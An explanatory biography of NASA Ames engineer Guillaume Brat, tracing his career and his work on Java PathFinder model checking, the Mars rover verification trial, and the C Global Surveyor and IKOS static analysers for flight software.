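# Guillaume Brat: career and work in software verification at NASA Ames

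## Education, employers and posts

Guillaume Brat is a computer engineer who works on software verification at NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California. He has worked at Ames since June 1999, first employed by outside organisations and later, it appears, by NASA itself. He helped write Java PathFinder, which searches Java programs for errors, and C Global Surveyor and IKOS, which use a different method to look for errors in the C code that runs on spacecraft and aircraft. For some years he led Robust Software Engineering (RSE), the Ames group that develops such tools. His more recent work concerns autonomous aircraft and how to show that a machine-learning component is safe enough to fly.

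### The basic concepts

Engineers mostly check software by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and examining the output. Testing can reveal errors, but it cannot guarantee that none remain, as Brat and Arnaud Venet, a static analysis specialist who worked with him at Ames, point out in *Precise and Scalable Static Program Analysis of NASA Flight Software*. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee by using mathematics to show that a program or design has a stated property in every case covered, not only in the cases tested.

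Brat has worked with two families of methods. One, model checking, systematically explores the states a program can reach, looking for any that break a stated property. A state is a snapshot of the program at one moment, and the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the program. Brat and Jonsson wrote in a 2005 conference paper, *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, that the method was practical for programs of up to a few thousand lines of code.

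Static analysis checks a program's code for errors without running it. The kind Brat has used most, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with safe approximations, such as ranges, so that one analysis covers all executions. Suppose an array has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the program reads cell i. If the analyser shows that i is always between 0 and 7, the read is safe. If it can only show that i is between 0 and 12, it must issue a warning.

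An analysis is sound if it never calls an operation safe when that operation can fail. The drawback of soundness is false alarms, which are warnings about operations that are in fact safe. In the example, the range of 0 to 12 may be too loose because i never actually exceeds 9. Whether anyone uses the tool depends on how many false alarms it gives. Brat and Venet remark that an analyser that marked half of all operations as potentially dangerous would bring no benefit.

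Brat's 2017 paper on verification and validation (V&V), *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, gives the definition of "sound" backwards, describing sound analysers as those that never report an error when there is none. This looks like a slip, because the same paper credits IKOS with certifying the absence of run-time errors, which requires soundness in the usual sense.

### Austin and the algebra of waiting

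Brat earned his M.Sc. and Ph.D. in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. The author biography in his paper with Venet gives the year as 1998. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 1994 conference paper on fault tolerance for distributed Ada programs, written with three co-authors.

Vijay Garg supervised Brat's thesis, "An Algebraic approach for periodic real-time systems", dated December 1998. The thesis is about discrete event systems, which Garg lists among his fields along with distributed systems and software engineering. These systems move forward through separate events, such as parts arriving at a machine or messages arriving at a computer, and Brat studied when those events happen.

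The difficulty is waiting. An assembly step that needs two parts cannot start until the later one arrives. If the parts leave their machines at times x and y, and take a and b minutes to travel, the step starts at max(x + a, y + b). The maximum makes this awkward for ordinary algebra. In (max,+) algebra, "addition", written ⊕, means taking the maximum, and "multiplication", written ⊗, means adding. The starting time then becomes

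(a ⊗ x) ⊕ (b ⊗ y),

which has the same shape as the linear expression ax + by. Multiplication still distributes over addition, because a + max(x, y) equals max(a + x, a + y). A whole network of events that wait for one another therefore turns into a set of linear equations, and a good part of linear algebra still applies. Subtraction does not survive, since nothing can undo a maximum.

Brat and Garg (1998), in *A (Max,+) Algebra for Periodic Timed Discrete Event Systems*, applied this to timed event graphs, which are networks of this kind. Their algebra works on infinite sequences of event times rather than single times. A computer cannot store an infinite sequence, so they used only periodic ones, which have a finite description that they called a signal.

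Parts arrive at a machine every five minutes, at times 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. The machine alternates between slow parts, which take 3 minutes, and quick parts, which take 1. Adding these delays to the arrival times gives finishing times of 5, 8, 15, 18 and so on. The finishing times are also periodic, since each pair comes 10 minutes after the previous pair, so the numbers 5 and 8 and that rule describe the whole sequence.

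This position-by-position addition is the pointwise delay. Here Brat and Garg departed from the (max,+) algebra of the mathematician Stéphane Gaubert, who defined delay as the sup-convolution of two signals. With positions numbered from 0, the output at position n is the largest of the sums d(k) + x(n − k) for k from 0 to n, where d is the sequence of delays and x the sequence of arrivals. Under this definition, the same machine's second output is the larger of 3 + 7 and 1 + 2, which is 10, and the full result is 5, 10, 15, 20. Every part, including the quick ones, comes out as though it needed 3 minutes.

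Choosing different delays does not help. The first delay has to be 3 to give a first output of 5, and then the second output can't be earlier than 3 + 7 = 10, but the machine finishes at 8. The pointwise delay can therefore describe some simple alternating machines that sup-convolution cannot. Brat and Garg state the general result that their delay is the more expressive of the two.

They also built the algebra into an automated tool that computes supremal controllers. A controller can hold back only some events, and must keep the system's timing within a specification. The supremal controller is the largest solution that does this, in the ordering the theory defines. The University of Texas at Austin's *Selected Publications* includes earlier work on this control problem by Garg and D. D. Cofer, from 1993 to 1995, followed by three papers by Brat and Garg, all from 1998.

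In the last of the three papers, presented in December at the Real-Time Systems Symposium, they moved on to systems whose behavior is not fixed in advance. They treated a class of these systems hierarchically and, as an example, checked the timing constraints of an "intelligent" structural control system. They used convolution again, so the pointwise delay had not made it redundant.

This work somewhat resembles what Brat did next. The control problem is to find the largest solution of a set of constraints. Static analysis by abstract interpretation, as Brat and Venet describe it, turns the program into equations and looks for their smallest solution, since a smaller solution means fewer false alarms. The resemblance is not enough to conclude that one led to the other, because Brat's biography treats them as separate subjects and he had started on static analysis before he finished the doctorate.

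### MCC, Ames and the contractors

Brat started at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industry research consortium in Austin. According to the biography in Brat and Venet, from 1997 he was technical lead on a project there that built static analysis tools for checking programs. He left for Ames in June 1999 and joined its Automated Software Engineering group. By 2001, according to dblp, he had published with his colleague Willem Visser on combining static analysis with model checking.

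Some researchers at Ames are employed by companies, universities or non-profit bodies that have contracts or agreements to supply them. They work at the centre alongside civil servants and write papers with them. KBR, an engineering company, has a contract to provide technical expertise to Ames's Intelligent Systems Division, which includes RSE. Corina Pasareanu, a long-standing colleague of Brat's, says on a CMU CyLab page that she does her research in the RSE group at Ames as an employee of Carnegie Mellon University. *Robust Software Engineering at NASA Ames Research Center* (Hulse, Irshad and colleagues, 2025), which presented the group's work to a company in California, has three authors from Ames's staff, two from KBR and one from Wyle, another contractor.

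Brat's employers have to be identified from the title pages of his papers. The title page of his paper with Venet lists Kestrel Technology, a Californian software company, directly above an Ames postal address and NASA e-mail addresses. The biography at the back nevertheless describes Venet as a research scientist at NASA Ames, so such descriptions reveal little about who pays a researcher. The paper cites a June 2004 conference paper and treats NASA's DART spacecraft, launched in April 2005, as still to come, so the two men must have written it between those dates. It is unclear who employed Brat from 1999 until then.

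He soon changed employer. In their 2005 paper, Brat and Jonsson gave their affiliation as USRA/RIACS, the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science, which the Universities Space Research Association ran at Ames. Brat gave the same affiliation on the slides for a 2007 lecture, *Software Verification for Space Applications*. Although his employer had changed, the slides still listed him in the Automated Software Engineering group.

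Carnegie Mellon came next, though the evidence is thinner. NASA's report server lists Brat as the author of a talk on the agency's research into verifying flight-critical systems, and gives the university as his affiliation. The record number begins with 2010, which suggests but doesn't confirm the year.

By May 2016, Brat's affiliation was NASA Ames itself, as listed in a NASA memorandum, *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016). He therefore probably became a NASA employee between about 2010 and 2016, but no source gives the date. Firmer evidence that he was an employee is NASA's record for *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (Brat, 2025), a set of slides he wrote alone. The record is labelled "Work of the US Gov.", the usual label for what federal employees write as part of their job.

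### Leading Robust Software Engineering

The Automated Software Engineering group seems to have become RSE, or at least to have supplied many of its people. Thomas Pressburger, Johann Schumann and Michael Lowry, who wrote a paper with Brat in 2001, appear on RSE's page, NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*. RSE develops tools for each stage of software development, from writing requirements to monitoring systems in operation. A subgroup writes flight software for small spacecraft.

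Joseph Coughlan led RSE from 2009 to 2015. Brat was its lead by 2017, when he used the title in the footnote to his name. He may have taken over directly from Coughlan, but someone else could have held the post in between.

He still held it, or held it again, when the software company GrammaTech interviewed him for its *To the Moon and Beyond*. The interview is undated but mentions a 2019 merger of coding standards, so it dates from that year or later. In it, Brat says his group develops code for small satellites and lunar flights in cycles of two to three weeks, with a great deal of testing, including the static analysis that NASA requires.

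The end of his tenure is just as hard to date. NASA's page for the group listed Sandy Lozito as acting lead in February 2026. The page was the same in August 2026, when it listed no deputy and included Brat among the 37 group members. His slides from April 2025 gave only the group's name under his own. He may have stepped down by then, but people often leave their titles off slides, and he had done so in 2021 too. The evidence shows only that he led RSE in 2017 and at some time in or after 2019, and that he no longer led it in February 2026.

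### The post in System-Wide Safety

Brat's home group is RSE, but much of his work since about 2020 has been for System-Wide Safety (SWS), a project in NASA's aeronautics programme. Misty Davies, also a member of RSE, managed SWS in 2021, when Brat was a senior figure in the project.

The evidence for his post is an organisation chart from May 2021, which he included in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a talk on European guidance for machine learning in aviation. The chart lists "Dr. Terry Morris / Dr. Guillaume Brat" without a title, although it gives titles for the project's manager, deputy manager and chief advisers. There are four such entries and four "technical challenges", the large research goals into which NASA divides such a project, so each entry probably corresponds to one challenge.

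Morris and Brat's challenge was almost certainly the fourth, Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance. Morris, from the Langley Research Center in Virginia, and Brat, from Ames, presented its overall approach when NASA closed the challenge with a meeting in Washington on 24 April 2025. In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat (2025) describe the aim as recommendations and guidelines that an authority could use to certify aircraft systems containing AI. So Brat probably led the challenge jointly with Morris, one for each centre, but his exact title is unknown.

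At the same meeting, Brat reported separately on Ames's share of the work, which included more than ten tools. He credited each of the main ones to named researchers and gave a technical contact for nearly every tool, but listed himself beside none of them. By then, Ivan Perez was the contact for IKOS, which Brat had helped create. This fits a role coordinating the research and representing it to industry and regulators better than one writing the tools.

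In 2013 Brat edited the proceedings of the NASA Formal Methods symposium with Neha Rungta and Venet, and in 2024 he served on its programme committee and chaired a panel on trusted autonomy for space and aviation, according to his conference profile, *Guillaume P. Brat*. His latest documented position, from NASA's page of August 2026, is member of RSE at Ames.

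## Model checking Java programs and the Mars rover trial

During NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission in July 1997, the spacecraft reset itself at unpredictable moments and lost science data. The cause was unlucky timing among three processes running at once. Lowry reports in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* the later judgement that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, could not have exposed the problem.

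Java PathFinder (JPF) looks for errors that depend on timing. These occur in programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time or take turns on one processor. The programmer doesn't control when each thread takes its turn, so a program can pass every test and still fail later when the timing is different.

*Model Checking Java Programs Using Java PathFinder* (Havelund and Pressburger, 1999) describes the first JPF, which Brat did not work on. It translated Java into Promela, the input language of an existing model checker, Spin. Promela lacks floating-point numbers, among other features, and the translator needed source code, which programmers often don't have for the libraries they use. Klaus Havelund then joined Willem Visser, Brat and SeungJoon Park in building a second JPF that runs Java programs directly. *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund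 and colleagues, 2002) gives the full account, with Flavio Lerda as a fifth author. Its title page lists Brat under Kestrel, so his link with that company goes back at least to April 2002. The same five argued in their slides, *Java Model Checking*, that programmers would use a model checker only if it accepted real programs.

### How Java PathFinder works

A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a program called a virtual machine executes. An ordinary virtual machine runs the threads in one order. JPF has its own virtual machine, which a search procedure controls. Whenever more than one thread could run next, the search picks one and continues. When it can go no further, it backs up and picks another. It also stores every state it visits, so it can back up when it reaches one it has already explored. If a state violates a specified property, JPF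 outputs the steps that led there, which the programmer can replay.

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each thread reads the counter and then writes back the value it read plus 1. The result should be 2, but if both threads read before either writes, both read 0 and write 1, so one update is lost.

With two steps per thread, there are six possible orderings. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 2. The other four lose an update. If the programmer asserts that the final value is 2, JPF will reach one of those four and report it, such as thread A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes.

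Storing states helps even in this example. The six orderings branch through 19 points if followed separately, but only 12 of these are different states, assuming that a thread discards its copy of the counter when it finishes. For instance, once both threads have read 0, it makes no difference which read first. But the saving does not keep pace with the growth as threads and steps are added. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 orderings, and three such threads have more than 5 trillion.

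Besides assertions, JPF checks for deadlocks, in which threads wait for one another forever, and checks properties about the order of events. It can't follow code outside Java, such as calls that read files or use a network, and the user has to supply a model of the program's environment. It was also at least ten times slower than Spin, but Visser and colleagues accepted the slower speed in exchange for a design that others could understand and extend.

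### Reducing the number of states

The state of a Java program is large because it includes each thread's position and unfinished method calls, and the contents of every object. When the team stored states whole, 512 megabytes of memory held about 50,000 of them, and JPF processed about 20 a second. Because most steps change only a small part of the state, the team stored each distinct part once, in tables, and represented a state as a list of positions in those tables. The same memory then held millions of states. After the team also used the compressed form for backtracking, JPF processed 6,000 to 10,000 states a second.

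Compression reduces the memory each state takes but not the number of states. Partial order reduction lowers that number by skipping redundant orderings. If two threads each change only their own data, the order of those changes can't matter, so JPF needs to try only one order. Symmetry reduction treats states as the same if they differ only in some irrelevant way, such as where an object sits in memory. In a small program whose two threads each create an object, JPF explored 258 states without either reduction, 105 with symmetry reduction, 68 with partial order reduction and 38 with both. On larger programs, partial order reduction cut some runs from hours to minutes.

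Slicing removes statements that can't affect the property in question. JPF borrowed its slicer from Bandera, a set of tools from Kansas State University.

Abstraction replaces data with something coarser. If all that matters about a number x is whether it equals 0, a true-or-false variable B can replace it. The statement that adds 1 to x then becomes one that sets B to false if B is true, and otherwise sets B to true or false at random. The random choice is necessary because B doesn't show whether a nonzero x was −1, so JPF tries both values.

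The abstract program can therefore do everything the original can, and sometimes more. If it has no errors of the kind being checked, neither does the original, but an error in it may be a false alarm. Corina Pasareanu, then in the Kansas State group, added a mode to JPF that searches only paths without random choices. Any error on such a path is real. If the search finds none, the original program may still have one.

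Partial order reduction needs static analysis to establish which statements are independent, and Brat probably contributed most to this part of the work. The paper doesn't specify who did which part, but it cites separate publications by Lerda and Visser on compression and by Havelund on analysing single runs, and Brat had come to Ames from a static analysis project.

An imprecise static analysis makes the reduction less effective, because if it can't rule out that two variables refer to the same object, it has to treat the statements that use them as dependent, and JPF must try both orders. Brat and Visser devoted a 2001 paper, *Combining Static Analysis and Model Checking for Software Analysis*, to using the two methods together. According to the 2002 article, the JPF team doubted that the computer scientist Patrick Cousot's proposal to run the methods in parallel was practical, because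 they run at such different speeds. The team preferred to alternate them, so that the results of each could make the other more precise.

### Errors in real code

In May 1999 the Remote Agent, an AI-based controller developed at Ames, deadlocked in space, and the ground crew had to put the spacecraft on standby. One of its threads, the Planner, waited for signals from another, the Executive. Before going to sleep, the Planner checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. If the Executive sent a signal after that check but before the Planner went to sleep, the Planner missed it and stayed asleep. The fix was to make the check and the wait a single step that no signal could interrupt, as the programmers had done everywhere else the pattern occurred.

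The ground crew had already found the cause when it challenged the Ames group to find it by model checking. The group succeeded with the first JPF, but a code review had narrowed the search to a passage resembling an error that the group had found with Spin before the flight. The group modelled only that passage, in Java, although the original was in Lisp.

A later experiment with the second JPF was closer to a real search. The team added threads until the model had more than 10^60 states. JPF ran the program once and detected that the Planner and the Executive used the counter without a common lock, which would normally prevent simultaneous access. It then explored only those two threads and found the deadlock within 25 seconds.

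The other case was DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell developed for business aircraft. Its developers had noticed a subtle error that testing had missed. They gave Ames about 1,000 lines of the C++ code without describing the error, and the researchers found it with Spin. The researchers then translated the code into Java and tried JPF, already knowing what to look for. JPF ran for hours without finding the error, but found it almost at once after the team turned on partial order reduction. One of Honeywell's developers had written the 75-line Java assertion that exposed the error.

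Both cases show that JPF could find real errors in real designs, although it was not the first tool to find them in either case. JPF was also limited by program size. The team routinely analysed programs of 1,000 to 5,000 lines, and thought it naive to expect model checking to handle 100,000.

ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave the original 2000 conference version of the paper its 2020 Impact Paper Award, which judges papers by their influence since publication. The named recipients are Visser, Havelund, Brat and Park. This is the "Impact paper" listed in Brat's conference profile under ESEC/FSE 2020, a software engineering conference.

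### The Mars rover trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2004) compared JPF with other ways of finding errors, including ordinary testing. The ten authors are listed alphabetically, so Brat's name coming first does not indicate how much of the work he did.

The software came from K9, an experimental rover at Ames. The rover's Executive used several threads to carry out plans such as "drive, then start the next drive within ten seconds". The full program had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 performed the main functions. The organisers translated a reduced version into 7,300 lines of Java, and another into 4,500 lines of C for the static analysis tool.

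The organisers then took 12 old errors from the developers' records to put back into the program. They used one in training and another turned out to be unreachable, which left ten: four deadlocks, one data race (two threads using the same variable at once, with at least one of them changing it) and five errors in carrying out plans. They made three versions of the program with seven errors in each, some of them repeated.

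Eight people took part, four of them Ames computer scientists and four graduate students on internships. They worked in pairs, one pair to each method, and had three days of training before spending 16 hours on each version. One pair used ordinary testing and another used JPF. The third pair did runtime analysis with JPaX, which infers possible deadlocks and races from a single run, and DBRover, which checks a run against written timing rules. The last pair used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial static analyser.

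Brat and colleagues left the PolySpace pair out of the comparison because it had different code and was looking for different errors. The pair's analyses usually took about eight hours. The pair overlooked some obvious errors among the many warnings but found four others by reading the code closely.

For the other three pairs, the clearest differences were in the errors that depend on timing:

| Error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking (JPF) |
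|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtle deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race, in all three versions | Missed | Found in every version | Found in the last version |

JPaX could not have found the most complex deadlock, which was of a type it doesn't detect.

The runtime pair also did best on the plan errors, but its tools contributed little to that result. Writing rules for DBRover took so long that the pair mostly compared printed output with what it expected, as the testers did. One member also studied the code enough to know it about as well as its developer did. The testers missed two errors that malformed plans would have triggered. They had meant to try such plans but did not do so systematically.

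JPF was slow on a program of this size, so it ran almost constantly in the later versions. The organisers had supplied an abstraction that replaced all timing with random choices, which soon produced a false alarm that took the pair hours to diagnose. They replaced the abstraction with a more realistic model of time that could miss errors. False alarms became fewer from one version to the next.

The organisers warned that the results could not be generalised, since there were too few participants for statistically valid conclusions. They had also given each method to the people who knew it best, and one of the JPF pair had helped develop the tool, so the effects of skill and method are hard to separate. The choice of errors probably favoured testing, since developers had already found all of them, which makes testing's poor result on deadlocks and races more convincing.

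The treatment of unplanned errors, by contrast, favoured JPF. The participants reported 18 previously unknown errors, and the organisers excluded them all because they couldn't tell how many were duplicates. Testing and runtime analysis found many of these errors. JPF found two, and another pair had also found each of them. The trial is therefore fair evidence that JPF and JPaX find timing errors that testers miss, but it doesn't reliably show which method finds the most errors overall.

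The organisers later combined the methods in a new framework. A model checker generates every plan up to a given size, along with the rules each plan should obey, and a monitor checks the rover software as it carries out the plans. They also mention that the trial inspired a rewrite of the Executive.

### From Java to C++

JPF began with a feasibility study in 1999 and continued after it ended. According to the project's website, as quoted in Safari Books Online's *Dynamic Checking with NASA's Java PathFinder*, JPF had spread to universities and industry and had helped find defects in real spacecraft.

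NASA's flight software, however, was mostly in C, with C++ to follow. The JPF team first tried translating C++ into an extended form of Java bytecode, and NASA Ames Research Center's *Practical Model Checking* reports that this worked on small examples. In his 2007 lecture slides, Brat describes a planned C++ model checker, MCP, that would instead work directly on the output of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework. It was planned because NASA was writing the software for its new crew vehicle and launcher in C++. MCP was to share LLVM with a static analyser and a tool for symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Brat also sketches how the tools might pass results to one another, including the information for partial order reduction that JPF had taken from static analysis, but he gives no results for MCP.

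## Finding errors in flight software by static analysis

The flight software of the Mars Exploration Rovers had about 540,000 lines of C, roughly a hundred times the size of the programs that JPF could routinely handle. Brat used abstract interpretation for code on that scale, working mainly with Venet. According to the biography in Brat and Venet, Venet built commercial analysers at PolySpace Technologies after taking his doctorate under Radhia Cousot, who developed the theory with Patrick Cousot in the 1970s. In a 2003 article about Brat and Venet's work, NASA estimated that only about 20 people in the world were developing efficient algorithms for abstract interpretation.

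### Deriving ranges without running the program

Brat's 2007 lecture introduces abstract interpretation with a counter, n. It starts at 0, and a loop adds 1 to it as long as it is below 1,000. The analyser gives each point in the program a range that covers every value n can have there, and writes an equation for each range:

- when the loop tests its condition: A = {0} ∪ C
- at the start of the loop body: B = A ∩ (−∞, 999]
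- after the addition: C = B + 1
- after the loop: D = A ∩ [1000, ∞)

The program can reach the test either from the start or from the end of the previous round, so A combines 0 with C. Here ∪ means the smallest range that covers both, and ∩ means the overlap.

The analyser solves these equations using a shortcut called widening. Without it, starting with A = {0} and applying the equations repeatedly would give A = [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on for a thousand rounds, which is no better than running the program. With widening, since the upper end keeps rising, the analyser treats it as unlimited and sets A to [0, ∞). The loop condition then limits B to [0, 999], so C is [1, 1000]. Putting C back into the first equation, a step called narrowing, reduces A to [0, 1000], and D can only be 1000.

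These equations also have a looser solution, in which A and C are both (−∞, 1000] and B is (−∞, 999]. It is safe, but it allows n to be negative, so if the program used n as an array index, the analyser would warn about an error that can't happen.

The same reasoning catches a real error from a science payload on the International Space Station. A loop fills an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, using i as the index. After the loop, another statement writes to element i if a condition holds. With 10 in place of 1,000, the equations show that i is exactly 10 by then, so the write always falls outside the array. A test that never meets the condition would miss the error. Even when the write happens, the program may not crash, because the write may only overwrite whatever is next in memory. Brat describes such errors as among the most common at run time and among the hardest to trace.

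### The PolySpace trials

The Ames team started with PolySpace Verifier, the commercial tool that one pair used in the rover trial. In *Precise and Efficient Static Array Bound Checking for Large Embedded C Programs*, Venet and Brat (2004) trace its origin to the 1996 explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket, caused by an overflow in an arithmetic conversion. The tool's first version could analyse more than a million lines of Ada.

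The C version did not scale as well. Between the summers of 2002 and 2003, the team ran it on parts of the software for Mars Pathfinder, Deep Space 1 and the Mars Exploration Rovers. It found uninitialised variables, out-of-bounds array accesses and overflows. The errors were minor in the rover code but serious in the space station payload. The team had to modify the code slightly and cut it into pieces of 20,000 to 40,000 lines. Venet and Brat reported that each piece took 8 to 12 hours, though Brat's slides give 24 hours for 40,000 lines. About 20% of the checks still ended in warnings, which Brat told NASA was a lot to verify in a mission.

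In the slides, he rated the tool useful but not effective. Developers had reason to want such a tool because Mars missions tested their software on a bench that ran day and night in eight-hour sessions, and a run-time error meant losing the session.

### How C Global Surveyor works

Venet and Brat then wrote their own analyser, C Global Surveyor (CGS). They believed no analyser could work well on every C program, so they designed CGS for one family: the Pathfinder software and its descendants on Deep Space 1 and the Mars Exploration Rovers. A group that included Patrick Cousot had taken the same approach for Airbus, and its analyser gave only 11 false alarms on 75,000 lines of code. But the Airbus code had a single thread and used a restricted part of C. Pathfinder had 23 threads, the rovers had more than 100, and the whole family relied heavily on pointers, variables that hold the address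 of other data. Venet and Brat therefore aimed only to match PolySpace's precision in much less time.

CGS first turns each function into equations. A typical function in these programs copies n numbers from one array to another, and there were thousands of such functions, some with up to 1,000 calls. The value of n is unknown inside the function, so a range for the index i can't show that an access is safe. CGS has to show that i never exceeds n − 1, so it keeps constraints between pairs of variables in the form x − y ≤ c, in this case i − n ≤ −1. It can also chain constraints, so that x − y ≤ c and y − z ≤ d give x − z ≤ c + d. When a call passes two ten-element arrays and sets n to 10, CGS can calculate that i is at most 9 without analysing the loop again.

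CGS measures positions in memory in bytes. If each number takes 8 bytes, element i begins 8 × i bytes into the array. Inequalities of the form x − y ≤ c cannot express this multiplication, so Venet and Brat stored the element size and the index as separate variables.

Speed was a bigger problem. The time needed to combine constraints grows with the cube of the number of variables, and in the first version a simple function with 20 pointers took more than 15 minutes. CGS was treating all the variables as related because it represented even a range such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 9 as a pair of constraints between x and a dummy variable equal to zero, which linked all the variables together. In the next version, each variable started in its own cluster, and CGS merged two clusters only when an operation linked them. It also grouped in advance the variables that changed in the same loop. The clusters averaged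 five variables, and the same function now took about 10 seconds.

CGS also has to work out which variables each pointer can point to. Suppose one thread stores the address of I in the first position of an array, another stores the address of J in the second, and a third copies the first position into a pointer P. CGS starts with a rough estimate in which both positions and P may point to either I or J. The numerical analysis shows which position each thread writes to, so after one round the estimate for the array is exact. The estimate for P still includes both I and J, because CGS computed it from the old estimate for the array. A second round shows that P points only to I. More precise index ranges thus improve the pointer estimates, which in turn improve the ranges.

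The map of shared memory ignores the order in which the threads run, so it is valid for every order. CGS therefore avoids the search through orderings that limits JPF, but it does not check for deadlocks or other timing errors.

The equations for Pathfinder alone were too large for a computer's memory. CGS kept them in a shared PostgreSQL database, from which several processors could each take a function to analyse. At the end it marked each memory access with a colour:

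- green: always within bounds
- red: always out of bounds
- black: never reached
- orange: possibly out of bounds, which means either an error on some paths or a false alarm

Neither paper specifies who contributed what to this design. The treatment of pointers and clusters draws on theory that Venet had published alone, and Brat had published the PolySpace trials with another colleague, so Venet probably led the work on the algorithms and Brat led the experiments.

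### The conflicting measurements

The published results for CGS differ, most of all for Pathfinder. Each 2004 time in the table is the sum of the average times for each phase on one processor.

| Software | Size (KLOC) | NASA, 2003 | Venet and Brat, 2004 | Brat and Venet, 2005 | Brat, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Pathfinder | 140 | 90–95%, 25–35 min | 75%, 1.3 h | about 85%, 1.5 h | 80%, 1.5 h |
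| Deep Space 1 | 280 | – | 79%, 2.9 h | about 85%, 3 h | 80%, 2.5 h |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | about 540 | – | – | about 85%, 1–2 days | 80%, 20 h |

The number of processors probably explains part of the difference in time. On four processors, the 2004 total for Pathfinder falls to 45 minutes. Adding more processors hardly reduced it further, so the 2003 version must also have been faster or done less work. One round of solving instead of two would have taken about half an hour on four processors, but precision after one round was only 64%, so stopping there can't explain how CGS reached 90%.

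The difference in precision has no clear explanation. The 2004 paper reports that CGS left 9,216 of Pathfinder's 37,044 checks as warnings, and 15,103 of 72,152 for Deep Space 1. The 2003 article gives no counts and describes a tool still in development, so the later range of 75 to 85% is better supported. In September 2004, three months after the detailed measurements came out, Machine Design's *Finding bugs in software* still repeated the early figure of 25 minutes and described 138,000 lines as "hundreds of thousands".

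By Brat's 2007 figures, CGS and PolySpace both had 80% precision on Pathfinder, but CGS could analyse the whole program at once, in far less time. CGS also just met the requirements Brat listed for NASA, which were at least 80% precision and less than 24 hours for a large system. Neither paper reports how many real errors CGS found in the three programs, two of which the team had used to tune the tool.

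The rover software took so long to analyze partly because its threads passed one another references to functions stored as integers. CGS couldn't track these references, so it had to assume that almost any function could call any other. On the first run, it put more than 10,000 of the program's 11,588 functions into a single group whose members might all call one another, and it had to analyze such a group repeatedly until the results stopped changing. Setting CGS to ignore some low-level functions cut the group to about 1,000.

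### Space station software and pointers to hardware

Three developers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center came to Ames to learn CGS and tried it on five of their own programs, which ranged from 7,000 to 55,000 lines. These included the controller of the space station's urine processor. The analyses took minutes on a laptop and had a precision of about 85%.

CGS did much worse on the controller for a rack of biological experiments on the station, a program of about 50,000 lines in five modules. Precision fell to 30%, and about 35% of the "certain" errors were not errors. Even the 30% overstates how well CGS did, because precision counts every definite verdict, including the wrong ones.

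The false errors came from pointers to hardware devices, whose sizes do not appear in the source code. CGS assumed a size of zero, so it treated every access through such a pointer as outside the device's memory and marked it red. Brat and Venet planned an interface through which users could supply the missing sizes. The missing sizes explain the false errors better than they explain the warnings, and Brat and Venet admitted that they could not yet say which coding practices had caused the precision problems.

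The analysis was also slow. Most modules took between 30 minutes and 2 hours, but one module of only 4,000 lines took 14 hours. Brat and Venet guessed that the laptop had spent most of that time freeing memory for reuse.

Venet and Brat had hoped that the database could do some of the computation, but it was far too slow, and its main benefit was handling requests from several processors at once. Distributing the work was also disappointing, because beyond four processors the time spent on communication cancelled out the gain. The final check of array bounds took about four times as long on eight processors as on two for Pathfinder, and about twice as long for Deep Space 1. Crashes were hard to trace because a failing process usually stopped without sending back any information. Venet and Brat concluded that specialised algorithms had been worthwhile but parallel computing had not. However,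 building a specialised analyser took a huge effort and rare expertise.

### IKOS

IKOS, short for Inference Kernel for Open Static Analyzers, was meant to reduce that effort. *IKOS*, a 2014 paper by Brat, Navas and colleagues, presented it as an open-source library of the difficult parts of an analyser, which others could use to build their own. Venet, who had left NASA by 2007, was a co-author and again gave an Ames address. The new target was aircraft software, because its certification rules had begun to accept abstract interpretation as evidence.

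IKOS kept the colours and still stored results in a database, but used SQLite instead of PostgreSQL. The way it reads programs changed more. Commercial analysers often reject the unusual C found in flight code, and all three that the team had licences for rejected Paparazzi, an autopilot for drones. GCC, an ordinary compiler, accepted it, so the team used a version of GCC that produces code for LLVM, the compiler framework that Brat had also chosen for MCP. IKOS translates that code into a simpler form before analysing it. With the library in place, an analyser for array bounds took fewer than 600 lines of C++, whereas the core of CGS had taken 20,000 lines of C.

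On four flight control programs, IKOS's precision ranged from 91 to 99%. The largest, Arduplane, had 278,000 lines and took six and a half minutes to analyse on a laptop, with a precision of 94%. Brat and colleagues write that IKOS usually leaves 1 to 2% of checks as warnings, against about 20% for CGS, but only two of the four programs were in that range, and the figures for the two tools come from different programs. Brat explains in a later tutorial, *IKOS*, that the tool assumes a program has a single thread and receives no interrupts. The Mars software that CGS analysed did not meet that assumption.

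The tutorial has results from BioSentinel, a small satellite for space biology. IKOS analysed 13 of its applications and left 172 warnings among 13,680 checks, with nearly half of the warnings in one application. The team found about 17 real bugs. In one of these, a program could write to position 16 of an array numbered 0 to 15, much like the error in the space station payload. IKOS reported it as a warning because only some commands led to the bad write. For most of the applications, the team used constraints between pairs of variables in small groups, as in CGS.

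The low warning rate depended partly on the users' work. The BioSentinel team wrote about 1,200 lines of code to model the software framework beneath the applications. The tutorial also recommends that programmers avoid patterns the analyser handles poorly, such as keeping all of an application's data in one global variable.

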